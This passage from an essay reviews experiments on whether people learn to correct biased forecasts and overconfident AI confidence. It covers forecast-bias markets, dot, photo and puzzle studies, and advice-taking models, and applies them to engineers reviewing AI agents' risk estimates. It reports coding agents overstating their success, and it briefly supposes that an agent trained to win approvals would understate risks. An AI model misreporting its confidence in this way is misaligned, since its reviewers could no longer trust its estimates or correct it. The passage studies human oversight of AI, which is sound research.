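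Nearly all of the improvement came in the first 20 rounds. After that, the students still chose against the algorithm about half the time, even though the feedback included how much they would have earned by always using it. They were rejecting good advice rather than discounting an optimistic estimate, so the result bears only indirectly on the present question. But it suggests that experience can improve people's choices when simply telling them the algorithm's accuracy does not, and that more experience doesn't always correct the remaining errors. Unlike the participants in the dot experiment, the students also had hunches of their own to weigh against the algorithm's advice.

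An older study by Stanciu and Fiser seems to contradict this view directly. Participants followed two advisers for 120 trials and saw the outcome each time, but didn't recalibrate the advisers' confidence afterwards. The advisers were supposedly human, and participants only watched during those trials, apart from occasional attention checks. When they later had to choose between the advisers, they got no feedback. Li and Steyvers's participants made a prediction on every trial and immediately saw whether it was wrong. If people learn from their own prediction errors, as the model assumes, making predictions may teach them more than watching does, though neither experiment tested this explanation.

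### Whether designers could leave the correction to users

Li and Steyvers infer that designers might be able to tolerate more miscalibration in an AI if its users can correct for it. A consistent bias would then be a minor problem that lasted only until users learned to adjust for it. This is appealing because users can make the correction without having access to the model or doing any statistical work.

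However, participants in the dot experiment learned to be careful from their own mistakes, after initially accepting 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers. Those mistakes harmed no one, but when the answers are changes to a live system, some of the mistakes a new reviewer learns from will be outages. Reviewers may also have to learn again each time the model is replaced.

Li and Steyvers name three limits of their study. Everything happened in one session, so they don't know whether the correction lasts or carries over to other tasks. Feedback was immediate, and they expect learning to be harder when it is late or missing. Feedback on errors was also plentiful, because the AI made 25 errors in 50 trials. The engineer's agent, which fails on 10% of the changes it rates at 2% risk, would make about five errors in 50 such changes.

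The third limit is that participants couldn't judge the answers for themselves. A software reviewer can read the code, run the tests or ask a colleague. This might speed up learning, since she would spot some errors without waiting for an outcome. It might also slow learning, because when her own check catches a mistake she has less need to learn how reliable the agent's confidence is.

The experiment also tested only one level of overconfidence. Participants corrected for most of it, but they might have corrected fully for a smaller bias, or for a smaller share of a larger one.

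## The view that people learn small biases but not large ones

In the 1990s, economists including Lucy Ackert and Bryan Church studied how the size of a bias affects learning. They gave people financial forecasts that were either slightly or far too optimistic. People learned to correct for the small bias but had much more trouble with the large one. In a market version of the experiment, even a second trading session didn't help with the large bias, although the researchers later found a condition under which it did.

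### Optimistic forecasts from stock analysts

Ackert, Church and Zhang (1999) were interested in stock analysts, whose forecasts of company profits tend to be too high. Their paper, *The Effect of Forecast Bias on Market Behavior*, cites press reports that analysts expected the profits of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to grow by 19% in 1999, while market strategists and economists expected 4.1%. Some analysts also have a motive for optimism, because their employer earns fees from the company they assess.

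Stock prices don't clearly show whether investors allow for analysts' conflicts of interest. Of two studies that Ackert and colleagues review, one found that prices didn't respond to reports from analysts with such a conflict, and the other found that they did. They also describe a 1995 experiment in which knowing about the analysts' incentives didn't necessarily change investors' view of a stock. Knowing why a forecaster might be too optimistic is apparently not enough to make people correct the forecast. An experiment can test whether experience does more, because the researchers set the bias and so know the right correction.

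The first experiments, in *An experimental examination of the effects of forecast bias* (Ackert, Church and Shehata, 1997), tested how individuals responded to forecasts with no bias, a small upward bias or a large one. According to the summary in the 1999 paper, people saw that the forecasts with a small bias were useful and learned to adjust for it, but had much more difficulty with the large bias. Most people kept acquiring the unbiased and slightly biased forecasts, while demand for the heavily biased ones was significantly lower.

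The same summary says that people struggled with the large bias because they didn't think the forecasts were useful. An earlier study by the same three researchers, *What Affects Individuals' Decisions to Acquire Forecasted Information?* (1996), gives this some support. It found that people's performance on judgement tasks depended on how useful they thought the information was. It also found that an optimistic bias didn't by itself make people think a forecast was useless. But people may instead have thought the forecasts were useless because they couldn't work out how to correct them.

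### A market with a forecast for sale

The 1999 experiment tested whether a market would do better than individuals. It used 15 markets of eight traders each, nearly all of them business or economics students. Each market ran for 12 four-minute periods. The traders bought and sold certificates that lasted one period and then paid a dividend to whoever held them. The traders knew that the dividend was random, with an average of $1,200 and a standard deviation of $400, so about two-thirds of dividends would fall between $800 and $1,600.

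At the start of every period, each trader received two certificates and $50,000 in laboratory money, and could then call out offers to buy or sell. Half of the traders, chosen at random each period, paid a 40% tax on their dividends. The tax gave people a reason to trade, because a certificate was worth more to someone who paid no tax.

Before trading began, each trader could buy a forecast of that period's dividend for $100. Every forecast contained a small random error, with a standard deviation of $30. In some markets that was the only error. Ackert and colleagues added $200 to every forecast in other markets, and $400 in the rest. They told the traders nothing about how accurate the forecasts were, but they announced the dividend at the end of each period, so anyone who had bought the forecast could see how far off it was.

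Traders could correct the forecast with simple subtraction. In the first period of the markets with first-time traders, the $400 version of the forecast was $1,933 and the dividend was $1,543. In the second, the forecast was $1,402 and the dividend was $1,030. A trader who had bought both forecasts knew they were $390 and $372 too high, so when the third forecast was $1,056, she could subtract about $380 and expect a dividend of roughly $675. The actual dividend was $665. She would have lost $391 on a certificate if she had believed the forecast and paid $1,056, and $535 if she had ignored it and paid the known average of $1,200.

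Nine of the markets, three at each level of bias, had first-time traders. The other six, two at each level, had experienced traders, who had been in an earlier market with the same bias and so had seen at least 24 dividends by the end.

### Two benchmark prices

A market price doesn't directly show what anyone believes, so Ackert and colleagues compared the last price of each period with two benchmarks. The first, the full revelation price, is the forecast minus its bias. A certificate should end up at this price if the people who bought the forecast correct it properly and their trading passes the information on to other traders. The second, the no revelation price, is $1,200, which is what a certificate is worth on average to people who know nothing about that period's dividend.

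In the third period of the example, the full revelation price was $656. A closing price of $800 would have been 22% too high, but still closer to $656 than to $1,200. Based on the 1997 results, the researchers expected prices to approach full revelation when the bias was zero or small, and to stay near $1,200 when it was large.

The results mostly followed this prediction. The gap in the table is the average distance between the closing price and the full revelation price, as a share of the full revelation price.

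| Forecast bias | Traders | Average gap | Closing prices nearer full revelation | Traders buying the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | First-time | 7.8% | 26 of 36 | 76% |
| None | Experienced | 4.9% | 21 of 24 | 79% |
| $200 | First-time | 18.9% | 27 of 36 | 75% |
| $200 | Experienced | 5.1% | 23 of 24 | 79% |
| $400 | First-time | 27.3% | 10 of 36 | 53% |
| $400 | Experienced | 26.6% | 8 of 24 | 56% |

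With a bias of $200, experience cut the gap from 18.9% to 5.1%, close to the gap in markets with no bias. With a bias of $400, experience made practically no difference (p = 0.906). Ackert and colleagues conclude that prices come to reflect a slightly biased forecast once traders have enough experience, but they find no evidence of this for a heavily biased one.

Traders in the $400 markets seem to have understood the trading itself. If everyone trades sensibly, the untaxed traders should end a period holding all the certificates. They held 83% when the traders were new and 88% when they were experienced, and the size of the bias had no significant effect on this share. So the poor prices probably came from trouble with the forecast rather than general confusion.

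The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The claim that experience helps with a small bias but not a large one depends on an interaction between bias and experience, and the test for that interaction narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.062). The test also treated 180 trading periods as separate observations, although the 12 prices in each market came from the same eight people. There were only two experienced markets at each level of bias, so the 5.1% figure comes from 16 traders, and two unusually able groups could have produced it. Still, an improvement of 14 points is much larger than one of less than a point, and the researchers had predicted this difference.

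### Whether traders ignored the large bias or believed it

As the server agent example showed, a reviewer who ignores an optimistic estimate makes different mistakes from one who believes it. The two benchmarks don't separate these cases, because neither is the price that would result if traders believed the forecast. But Ackert and colleagues list the forecasts for every period, which is enough to calculate that price. The next table compares the actual gaps with the gaps that would have appeared if every closing price had equalled the uncorrected forecast, or if every closing price had been $1,200.

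| Forecast bias | Traders | Actual gap | Gap if traders believed the forecast | Gap if traders ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | First-time | 19% | 19% | 33% |
| $200 | Experienced | 5% | 20% | 33% |
| $400 | First-time | 27% | 37% | 33% |
| $400 | Experienced | 27% | 40% | 33% |

First-time traders with the $200 bias seem not to have corrected the forecast at all. Of these traders' 36 closing prices, 27 were nearer to full revelation than to $1,200, which the researchers count as support for their prediction. But the number would have been 30 if the traders had believed every forecast completely. A forecast that is only $200 too high is usually nearer the truth than the average is, so prices can pass this test even if traders don't correct the forecast.

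The experienced traders with the $200 bias clearly corrected it. Of their 24 closing prices, 23 were nearer to full revelation, compared with the 14 that would have been if they had believed the forecasts. The experienced markets used different dividends from the first-time ones, but this can't explain the improvement, since believing the forecasts would have led to nearly the same gap in both.

The $400 markets are harder to interpret. Among first-time traders, 26 of 36 closing prices were nearer to $1,200. Believing the forecast would have produced only 15, so these traders seem to have largely ignored it. Among experienced traders, the number was 16 of 24, exactly what believing the forecast would produce, but their average gap was smaller than either believing or ignoring it would predict. A partial correction would fit that gap, since subtracting about $130 instead of the correct $400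 would have produced an average gap of 27%. A mixture of traders who believed the forecast, traders who ignored it and a few who corrected it would also fit.

The experiment therefore shows that these markets failed to correct the large bias, but it doesn't show that experienced traders disregarded the forecast.

### What the traders thought of the forecast

In a typical period, about three-quarters of traders bought the forecast when its bias was zero or $200, but only 54% did when it was $400. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). However, demand for the heavily biased forecast didn't fall as traders saw more of it. An average of 4.1 of the eight first-time traders bought it in the first six periods and 4.4 in the last six. Experience in an earlier market also had no real effect on demand.

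After the last period, the researchers asked the traders why they had kept buying the forecast or stopped. The most common answer, with 43 mentions, was that the forecast gave them a range or guide for trading. Another 39 answers were about the tax rate. Traders bought the forecast 78% of the time when they paid no tax and 61% when they did, probably because taxed traders mainly wanted to sell and had less use for a precise estimate of the dividend.

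Accuracy came up 37 times. Traders with the unbiased and $200 forecasts called them accurate, while traders with the $400 forecast called it inaccurate and therefore of little use. All three forecasts carried the same information, since each was the same number plus a constant. Correcting for the constant would have made the $400 forecast as useful as the others, but traders treated it more as if it were uninformative. Their reaction was understandable, because without a correction the $400 forecast was on average no closer to the dividend than the $1,200 that everyone already knew.

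Fourteen traders in the other markets also mentioned that they could work out the forecast from how other people were trading, but nobody in the $400 markets mentioned this. That fits the prices in the $400 markets, which revealed little of what the buyers of the forecast had learned.

### What the forecast was worth to its buyers

If prices fully reveal a forecast, people who didn't pay for it get it free, and those who bought it shouldn't end up richer than anyone else. Ackert and colleagues found roughly this in the unbiased and $200 markets, where only one of eight statistical comparisons came close to showing a difference. They expected buyers to do worse in the $400 markets, because they would be paying for a forecast they couldn't use.

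Among experienced traders, buyers of the forecast earned about a third of a dividend less in each period than non-buyers, after paying for the forecast (p = 0.04 on one test and 0.06 on another). Among first-time traders, buyers of the $400 forecast earned about a sixth of a dividend more than non-buyers, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The $100 fee was only about a tenth of a typical dividend, and a buyer who paid it and then ignored the forecast should have lost about $100. Experienced buyers lost much more, so most of their loss must have come from trading. Some of them probably still gave too much credit to the inflated figure and overpaid for certificates, which would also explain why closing prices in these markets look as if traders partly believed the forecast. The evidence is thin because it comes from only two markets and the difference is near the edge of statistical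 significance. But it suggests that people who have experience with a large bias can still be worse off for having seen the forecast, even when they say they don't trust it.

Ackert and colleagues were puzzled that people kept buying a forecast that didn't always repay its cost. They guessed that demand might fall after people had much longer experience with it.

### How a few good traders can correct a price

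A market can reach the right price even when many of its traders correct wrongly for a forecast's bias. *Asset Prices and Informed Traders' Abilities* (2004), a follow-up by the same researchers, examined this in 15 markets. Some markets had an unbiased forecast and others a biased one, and this time the biased forecasts varied less than the unbiased ones. Closing prices generally reflected the forecasts in both kinds of market.

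The individual traders did less well. Most could use an unbiased forecast properly, but a significant proportion couldn't use a biased one, usually because they adjusted too little. Prices were still right if enough traders who had bought the forecast knew how to use it and had enough influence on the market. Two such traders were enough with an unbiased forecast, but at least three were needed with a biased one.

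This changes how the 1999 results should be read. When experienced traders brought the price close to full revelation under the $200 bias, it might have been enough for three of the eight to have learned the correction, with the others following the price. In the markets that failed under the $400 bias, only about four of the eight traders bought the forecast in a typical period. If three capable buyers were needed there too, nearly everyone who bought it would have had to correct it properly, whereas a market with six buyers would have much more room for error.

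The market results for the small bias may be too encouraging about individuals. In a market, other people's trades can make up for those who adjust too little, but an engineer who approves server changes at night has no market to offset her error if she adjusts too little. The 1997 study did find, however, that people could learn a small correction on their own.

### When the forecast was public

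Ackert, Church and Zhang (2008), in *What affects the market's ability to adjust for optimistic forecast bias?*, qualified the finding about large biases by comparing markets in which the forecast was private with markets in which it was public. With private forecasts, prices again reflected an unbiased forecast even when traders were inexperienced, but adjusted for a small bias only when traders had experience. Prices adjusted for a large bias only when traders had experience and the forecast was also public.

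So people can learn to correct for a large bias, but they need more favourable conditions than for a small one. The more defensible version of this view is that learning becomes harder and more fragile as the bias grows.

When a forecast is made public, everyone sees it, including people who would not have paid for it, so everyone can compare it with the dividend afterwards. Everyone also knows that the others have seen it, which economists call common knowledge. A trader can then be more confident that other people's offers reflect the same forecast, and may find the price easier to interpret.

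A reviewer normally sees an AI agent's risk estimate whether she wants it or not, as the traders in the public markets did. If seeing every forecast helped the traders, she is in a fairly good position. If common knowledge helped them, the result has little bearing on a reviewer who works alone, though it could matter to a team that sees the same estimates and discusses the failures.

The public condition also makes the markets more like Li and Steyvers's dot experiment. Their participants couldn't decide early on that the AI's figures were useless and stop looking at them, as almost half of the traders did in a typical period with the $400 bias.

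### From dollars to probabilities

The traders were students playing for small sums. They received a thousandth of their laboratory profits, so overpaying for a certificate by $400 cost a trader 40 cents. They earned an average of $26 for about two hours, though they rated the money as fairly considerable, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale. An engineer whose mistake takes down a website has stronger reasons to get the correction right. But she might still miss it, because the traders' difficulty was at least partly in seeing that the forecast could be corrected.

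The traders had an easier task than a reviewer does in several ways. Their bias stayed the same throughout a session, while an AI agent's bias can change with the task, the model and when it is asked. They could correct every forecast by subtracting the same amount, but the right correction to a probability depends on where it falls on the scale. The forecasts were also extremely accurate apart from the bias. With an error of $30 and dividends that varied by $400, they would put two randomly chosen periods in the right order about 98% of the time. The coding agents tested by Kaddour and colleagues were barely better than chance at separating their working patches from their failing ones. Finally, a dividend revealed the bias almost exactly, whereas a server change either fails or doesn't, so one outcome is very little evidence of whether a stated 2% should have been 10%.

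If people fail to learn a large correction under such good conditions, they seem unlikely to learn one easily from an AI's record. But Ackert and colleagues deliberately told the traders nothing about the forecast's accuracy, whereas a company can tell its engineers that an agent tends to understate risk and show them its past estimates beside the results.

It is also unclear what counts as a large bias in an AI. One rough measure is the size of the bias in standard deviations of the thing being forecast. The traders' biases were half a standard deviation and one standard deviation of the dividend. For a task that either succeeds or fails, the standard deviation is the square root of p(1−p), where p is the success rate. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of its coding tasks, which gives a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. It overestimated the success rate of its finished patches by 55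 points, or 1.3 standard deviations, which is a larger bias than in the $400 markets. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 both had biases of about 0.8 standard deviations, between the traders' two biases. The engineer's hypothetical agent, which states a risk of 2% when the real risk is 10%, has a bias of less than 0.3.

By this measure, a reviewer might well learn to correct the server agent's estimates but might never learn to correct Gemini's estimates of its patches. The comparison is loose, because much of the spread in yes-or-no outcomes is luck that no forecast could remove, while luck accounted for almost none of the spread in the dividends. It also doesn't account for how often the reviewer sees a failure, which is rare with the server agent and common with the coding agents.

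Repeating the dot experiment with a larger bias could test the prediction more directly. Correcting its overconfident AI took a shift of only about 1 in log-odds, compared with 2.5 for Gemini's finished patches. An AI with Gemini's bias would be right only half the time when its stated confidence was 92%. If the size of a bias matters as much for probabilities as it did for the traders' forecasts, people who worked with such an AI for 50 trials should correct a much smaller share of its bias, or stop using its confidence altogether.

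## The view that people take stated confidence at face value

The traders in the $400 markets saw that something was wrong with the forecast, but in several other experiments, most people noticed nothing or kept trusting an adviser despite its poor record. Warnings didn't solve the problem, because people who were told that an AI was overconfident also rejected more of its good advice. On this view, people normally take a confidence figure at face value, and the learning that Li and Steyvers observed depended on unusually helpful conditions.

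### An overconfident AI that few people noticed

Jingshu Li (not the Li of the dot experiment), Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, using photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Participants guessed which city a photo showed, saw an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. On their own, people got about 65% of such photos right. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42 people, but its confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Participants practised on ten photos, answered a survey about the AI and then did 30 more photos, without finding out which answers were right. These figures are from the 2024 version of the paper, which the team later revised and retitled.

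In the survey, only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI said it was overconfident, less than the third expected if they had guessed at random among the three options. Most thought its confidence was about right, and they trusted it as much as the people with the calibrated AI trusted theirs.

People also accepted more bad advice from the overconfident AI, with a misuse rate of 41% compared with 28% for the calibrated one. The overconfident AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, and the calibrated AI's advice raised it by 11.9. If both groups started at 65%, they finished at about 72% and 77%. So overconfidence removed a good part of the benefit, but people still did slightly better than they or the AI would have done alone.

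The underconfident AI caused the opposite problem. People rejected more of its right answers, and their accuracy rose by just 6.5 points. Only 29% of them noticed that its stated confidence was too low.

However, these people had almost no way of noticing either bias, because their only clue was how often the AI agreed with them. If people and the AI make mistakes independently, and wrong answers divide evenly between the two wrong cities, someone who is right 65% of the time will agree with a 70% accurate AI on about 5.1 photos out of ten. The same person would agree with an AI that really was 80% accurate on about 5.6. Nobody could detect a difference of half a photo. The experiment therefore shows what people assume when they have nothing to learn from, but provides little evidence about whether they can learn.

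The bias was also small. Turning 80% into 70% takes a shift of about 0.5 in log-odds, roughly half the shift needed to correct the overconfident AI in the dot experiment. The market experiments suggest that a small bias is easier to correct once people see the outcomes, but it is harder to spot without them.

### Confident advice that happened to be wrong

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an AI's confidence is misleading in a particular case. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw the AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own answer. The researchers scripted the AI to get ten puzzles right, which made it about twice as accurate as people working alone, who had solved 26% of the puzzles in a pilot study.

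On eight puzzles, which Fregosi and colleagues call calibrated, the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven others, which they call miscalibrated, it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The remaining five answers were labeled medium confidence. The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by only 2 on the miscalibrated ones.

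Misleading confidence labels led people both to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice. Fregosi and colleagues compared how often people abandoned a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. The ratio was 0.14 when the AI's wrong answer had a low-confidence label and 0.46 when it had a high-confidence one, so confident errors did more damage, but most people who began with the right answer still kept it. On a similar measure of how often people kept their own wrong answer when the AI was right, the ratio was 0.53 for high-confidence advice and 5.96 for low-confidence advice. A low label therefore led people to reject most of the correct advice that could have helped them.

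This is good evidence that people follow confidence labels, but weak evidence that they fail to correct for an optimistic bias. The researchers chose the miscalibrated cases because their labels were misleading, and a calibrated agent would produce such cases too. If it rates ten server changes at 10% risk each, about one will fail, and an engineer who accepts all ten will be wrong about that one. She still read the agent's confidence correctly, since she knew that one of the ten would probably fail.

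Of the experiment's 20 puzzles, 15 had a high or low label. The label suited the answer eight times and misled seven times, so it was almost uninformative. Participants should have ignored it, which means a w of zero in the log-odds formula, but they gave it considerable weight. However, Fregosi and colleagues describe no feedback on the answers, so participants could discover that the labels were uninformative only by solving the puzzles, and most people couldn't solve them.

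Some people may have sensed the problem. Participants rated the advice as slightly more useful on calibrated puzzles than on miscalibrated ones, at 2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people intuitively detect a mismatch between confidence and correctness. But everyone got the same puzzles in the same order, with the same advice attached to each, so differences between the puzzles could also explain the gap. The confidence label affected ratings more than calibration did, with high-confidence advice scoring 2.48 for usefulness and low-confidence advice 1.87.

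### What a warning does

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants about the AI's bias before the ten practice photos, in case people didn't notice it themselves. One group read, "The AI you will collaborate with is overconfident", with an explanation of what that meant. They had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and tick a box confirming that they understood. During practice, they learned after each photo whether their own final answer was right, and at the end they learned how accurate the AI had been. They again got no feedback on the 30 photos that followed.

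This time, 74% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Most of them were probably repeating what they had read, because the ten practice photos couldn't have been strong evidence. The AI got seven right, and an AI that was truly 80% accurate would get seven or fewer right about a third of the time. More surprisingly, a quarter of the group still gave the wrong answer after reading the warning and ticking the box.

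The warning reduced misuse from 41% to 32%, but people also rejected more of the AI's right answers, raising the disuse rate by seven points. The two changes nearly cancelled out. The AI's help raised accuracy by 8.0 points, compared with 7.2 in the first experiment, and a difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.62). People with a calibrated AI gained 12.5 points, so the warning didn't make up for the overconfidence.

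When an AI is usually right, a general loss of trust can lead people to reject good advice. In the main task, the AI got 21 of the 30 photos right, so people who rejected all its advice would have rejected more good advice than bad. The imbalance is greater for the engineer with the server agent, because nine in ten of the changes that her agent rates at 2% risk are sound. If a warning makes her block more of these changes, most of the additional ones she blocks will be fine, unless she has some other way to tell which will fail.

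Li and colleagues think the warning damaged trust too broadly. Average trust in the overconfident AI's stated confidence fell from 4.9 to 4.2, which made sense, but trust in its answers also fell, from 5.2 to 4.4, although the answers were as accurate as before. People who trusted the AI's confidence less also tended to trust its answers less. Li and colleagues suggest that people judged the AI as they would a colleague, whose overconfidence can look like arrogance.

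The wording of the warning is another possible explanation. It gave an example of an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Someone who took the example literally would have read a typical stated confidence of 80% as 60%. People were right about 65% of the time without help, so she would have had good reason to prefer her own answer. The correct reading was 70%, which made the AI slightly more likely to be right.

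This can't be the full explanation, because the group with the underconfident AI read a similar warning about underconfidence, with the example of an AI that claims 70% and is right 90% of the time. Taken literally, the example should have made them follow the AI much more often. Their adoption rate, which measures how readily people took the AI's advice, rose only from 40% to 45%, and that could be chance. The rate was 59% for people with the calibrated AI. People who had been told that an AI was better than it claimed still used it less than they would have used an AI with accurate confidence. General distrust explains this better than a literal reading of the example does.

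Li and colleagues recruited participants for each experiment separately instead of randomly assigning who got a warning, which weakens the comparison between the experiments. They also combined the warning with feedback, so we can't tell what effect either would have had alone. The comparison within the second experiment is more reliable because it was randomised. Everyone in that experiment got both the warning and the feedback, but people with an overconfident AI still gained less from its advice than people with a calibrated one.

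### When disclosure changes the advice

In the photo task, the AI's behaviour stayed the same whatever people knew about it, but human advisers may change their advice when people are warned about them. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked advisers to study jars of coins and give advice on the coins' value to people who had a much poorer view of the jars. Some advisers earned more when the other person's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high, which gave the second group a reason to exaggerate. The researchers disclosed this conflict of interest to only some of the people receiving advice.

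People who knew about the conflict did discount the advice, but too little. The advisers exaggerated more when they knew about the disclosure, and this outweighed the extra discounting, so people made larger errors with the disclosure than without it. Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers may have been trying to make up for the discount they expected, or may have felt freer to mislead people who had fair warning.

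The first half of this result carries over to AI fairly directly, since a reviewer who knows that an agent leans towards optimism still has to guess how far. The second half needs a further assumption, since an agent's estimates won't become more optimistic just because a label on the reviewer's screen calls them optimistic. They might over time if developers trained the agent to win approvals, because an agent facing sceptical reviewers would then have to state lower risks to get the same changes approved.

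People discounted too little in the coin experiment and rejected too much good advice in the photo experiment. One reason may be that people who had barely seen a jar depended on the adviser's figure even if they distrusted it, while people who could recognise 65% of the cities unaided had a reasonable alternative. A software reviewer could be in either position, depending on how well she understands the change she is reviewing. In both experiments, people knew the direction of the bias but not its size. A warning that stated the size as a number would have solved this problem.

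### Too much trust after many outcomes

So far, the evidence for this view comes mostly from people who saw few outcomes or none. *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking* (Leong and Zaki, 2017) tested 26 people who saw many. They watched three financial advisers each make 36 predictions about whether the price of an invented stock would rise or fall. One adviser was right 75% of the time, one 50% and one 25%. Before each prediction, participants bet on whether the adviser would be right, and then they saw the outcome.

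The participants learned a lot. They bet on the best adviser 84% of the time and on the worst 23% of the time. But they bet on the middle one 67% of the time, although he did no better than a coin toss.

Betting on this adviser didn't hurt participants' odds, because any bet on a coin toss wins half the time. In the next stage, they predicted the price of another stock themselves, with a recommendation from one of the three advisers each time. Relying on the coin-tossing adviser now did hurt their odds, because they could have beaten chance by using the stock's recent trend. They still followed him 68% of the time and gave his advice at least as much weight as the trend. They made 72 predictions with each adviser, and since the price could only go up or down, they could see each time whether he had been right.

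After seeing 108 outcomes for each adviser, participants estimated the accuracy of the coin-tossing adviser at 58% and that of the best adviser at 81%, which were eight and six points too high. Their estimate for the worst adviser was 21%, close to the correct 25%. The remaining optimism was modest, but it persisted after far more feedback than most reviewers are likely to get on any one kind of task.

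### Hopeful beliefs that resist correction

Leong and Zaki explain this with a two-part model. The first part is an optimistic starting belief. They estimated from each person's bets that participants began, on average, by expecting an adviser to be right about 62% of the time. This is close to the result in the dot experiment, where people initially treated a stated confidence of 50% as about 65%.

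The second part is confirmation bias, a tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits what one already believes. People who trust an adviser can blame his mistakes on bad luck and still credit his skill when he is right.

The model expresses this as a rule. Suppose a participant expects an adviser to be right 62.5% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen eight predictions, five of them right. If his next prediction is correct, her estimate rises to six out of nine, or 66.7%. If it is wrong, ordinary Bayesian updating gives five out of nine, or 55.6%. But under the confirmation-bias rule, she treats the mistake as if there were some chance it was really a success. That chance equals the distance between her current estimate and 50%, here 12.5%. Her estimate then falls only to 57.7%.

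So a success raises her estimate by 4.2 points, and a failure lowers it by 4.8 points instead of 6.9. An adviser who alternates between success and failure will barely lose her trust. She explains away more of each failure when her trust is stronger. Once she expects an adviser to be wrong, the same rule leads her to give him too little credit for his successes. The full model also gives more weight to recent outcomes, which this example leaves out.

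The explanation needs both a hopeful starting belief and confirmation bias. Someone who started out hopeful but updated properly would eventually arrive at the truth. In Leong and Zaki's simulations, simulated people who updated properly were as likely to bet against the coin-tossing adviser as on him after about 20 predictions. Someone with confirmation bias but a neutral starting belief would have no systematic reason to lean towards trust.

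The model with confirmation bias fitted 19 of the 26 participants better than proper Bayesian updating did. The advantage was small. On average, the biased model gave the bets people made a probability of 65%, compared with 62% for the Bayesian model and 50% for guessing. In a second experiment, the biased model fitted 27 of 30 people better. These results support biased learning, but other departures from proper updating could produce similar bets.

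Li and Steyvers's participants seem to have done the opposite. With the overconfident AI, they lowered their general trust more after a failure than they raised it after a success. The two models measure learning differently, so their rates aren't directly comparable. But Leong and Zaki's model predicts that a reviewer who likes her agent would dismiss its first few failures as bad luck, whereas Li and Steyvers's predicts that a confident failure would correct her.

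### Better expectations at the start

If hopeful starting beliefs cause the problem, changing them should help. In their second experiment, Leong and Zaki introduced four advisers rated from one to four stars, supposedly based on past performance. The four-star adviser was right 75% of the time and the one-star adviser 25%. The two in the middle were both right half the time, so any difference in how people treated them had to come from the stars.

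People bet on the three-star adviser 76% of the time and on the two-star adviser 42% of the time. After 28 predictions from each, they still hadn't discovered that the two were equally good. When they later received recommendations, they followed the three-star adviser 74% of the time and the two-star adviser 48%.

The two-star rating was about right for an adviser who was no better than a coin toss. In the model, people's starting belief about him was 45%, and neither their bets on him nor their use of his advice differed clearly from the 50% that an unbiased person would show. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Leong and Zaki conclude that accurate expectations removed the optimistic bias. This is true, but people who started with the right belief had nothing to learn. People started with the wrong belief about the three-star adviser, and experience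 did little to correct it.

The third experiment tested whether other users' ratings could give people accurate expectations. One group worked with the advisers and rated them out of five stars, and a second group saw the average ratings before starting. The first group's ratings were too generous, and the second group ended up even more optimistic than the first. A company that relies on its engineers' general impressions of an agent might pass the same error on to new reviewers. Leong and Zaki recommend publishing figures on how advisers have performed.

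None of these financial advisers stated a confidence level. The participants were learning how often each one was right, which corresponds to b in the log-odds formula. The experiments didn't test whether people would also have learned to discount a particular adviser's "90% sure".

### Watching an overconfident adviser

Stanciu and Fiser tested this, although with supposedly human advisers, and expected experience to make people recalibrate. Participants first watched an adviser with well-calibrated confidence and one with biased confidence do a sorting task. They then did a similar task themselves and chose one of the two advisers to help on each trial.

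A person who takes stated confidence at face value picks the adviser who claims more confidence, while a person who has learned about the advisers' bias corrects their figures before choosing. The participants described earlier didn't learn to make this correction, even after 120 trials in which they saw the outcomes.

This is the most direct evidence for the face-value view, because stated confidence, a consistent bias and plenty of outcomes were all present. Its weakness is that participants mostly just watched until the feedback had stopped.

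### Why the dot experiment came out differently

Supporters of the learning view can reply that most of these experiments made learning difficult or impossible. People in the dot experiment saw an outcome on each of 50 trials and had only the AI's confidence to judge by. The table compares the designs on these points.

| Experiment | Outcomes people saw | Stated confidence | Other information about the answer |
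|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Steyvers | 50 | Yes | None |
| Li and colleagues, first experiment | None | Yes | The photo |
| Li and colleagues, second experiment | 10, with a warning | Yes | The photo |
| Fregosi and colleagues | None described | Yes | The puzzle |
| Leong and Zaki, first experiment | 36 per adviser, then 72 more | No | None at first, then the stock's trend |
| Stanciu and Fiser | 120, mostly by watching | Yes | The sorting task, once they chose between advisers |

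A lack of feedback is enough to explain the results of the first photo experiment and probably those of the puzzle experiment, so neither can show whether people would have learned to discount the AI's confidence if they had been given feedback. Both do rule out the idea that people are sceptical of an AI's confidence from the start. Jones and colleagues' study of people's conversations with AI assistants also suggests that feedback matters, since people trusted an assistant that was always wrong much less if they saw the correct answers.

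In the second photo experiment, most people knew about the bias and still did no better, so ignorance can't be the only obstacle. They may have needed more practice, since ten outcomes are far too few to learn a ten-point correction. People who have learned that an AI is overconfident, but not by how much, may well reject too much.

Neither explanation fits Leong and Zaki's experiment. People saw more outcomes for each adviser than the dot experiment provided in total. In the betting stage, they bet before hearing the prediction, so they had no competing information. They did have to keep track of three advisers instead of one, and at that stage they had no reason to correct their view of the coin-tosser. But they had a reason in the later stage, and they still relied on him too much.

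The results of these two experiments are more similar than their conclusions suggest, because Li and Steyvers emphasise how much people learned and Leong and Zaki emphasise the error that remained. Leong and Zaki's participants learned to tell good advisers from bad ones but remained somewhat too hopeful. Li and Steyvers's participants did not fully correct either. Even with the standard AI, which had no bias, by the end they read a stated 50% as about 57%, close to the 58% that Leong and Zaki's participants gave the coin-tosser.

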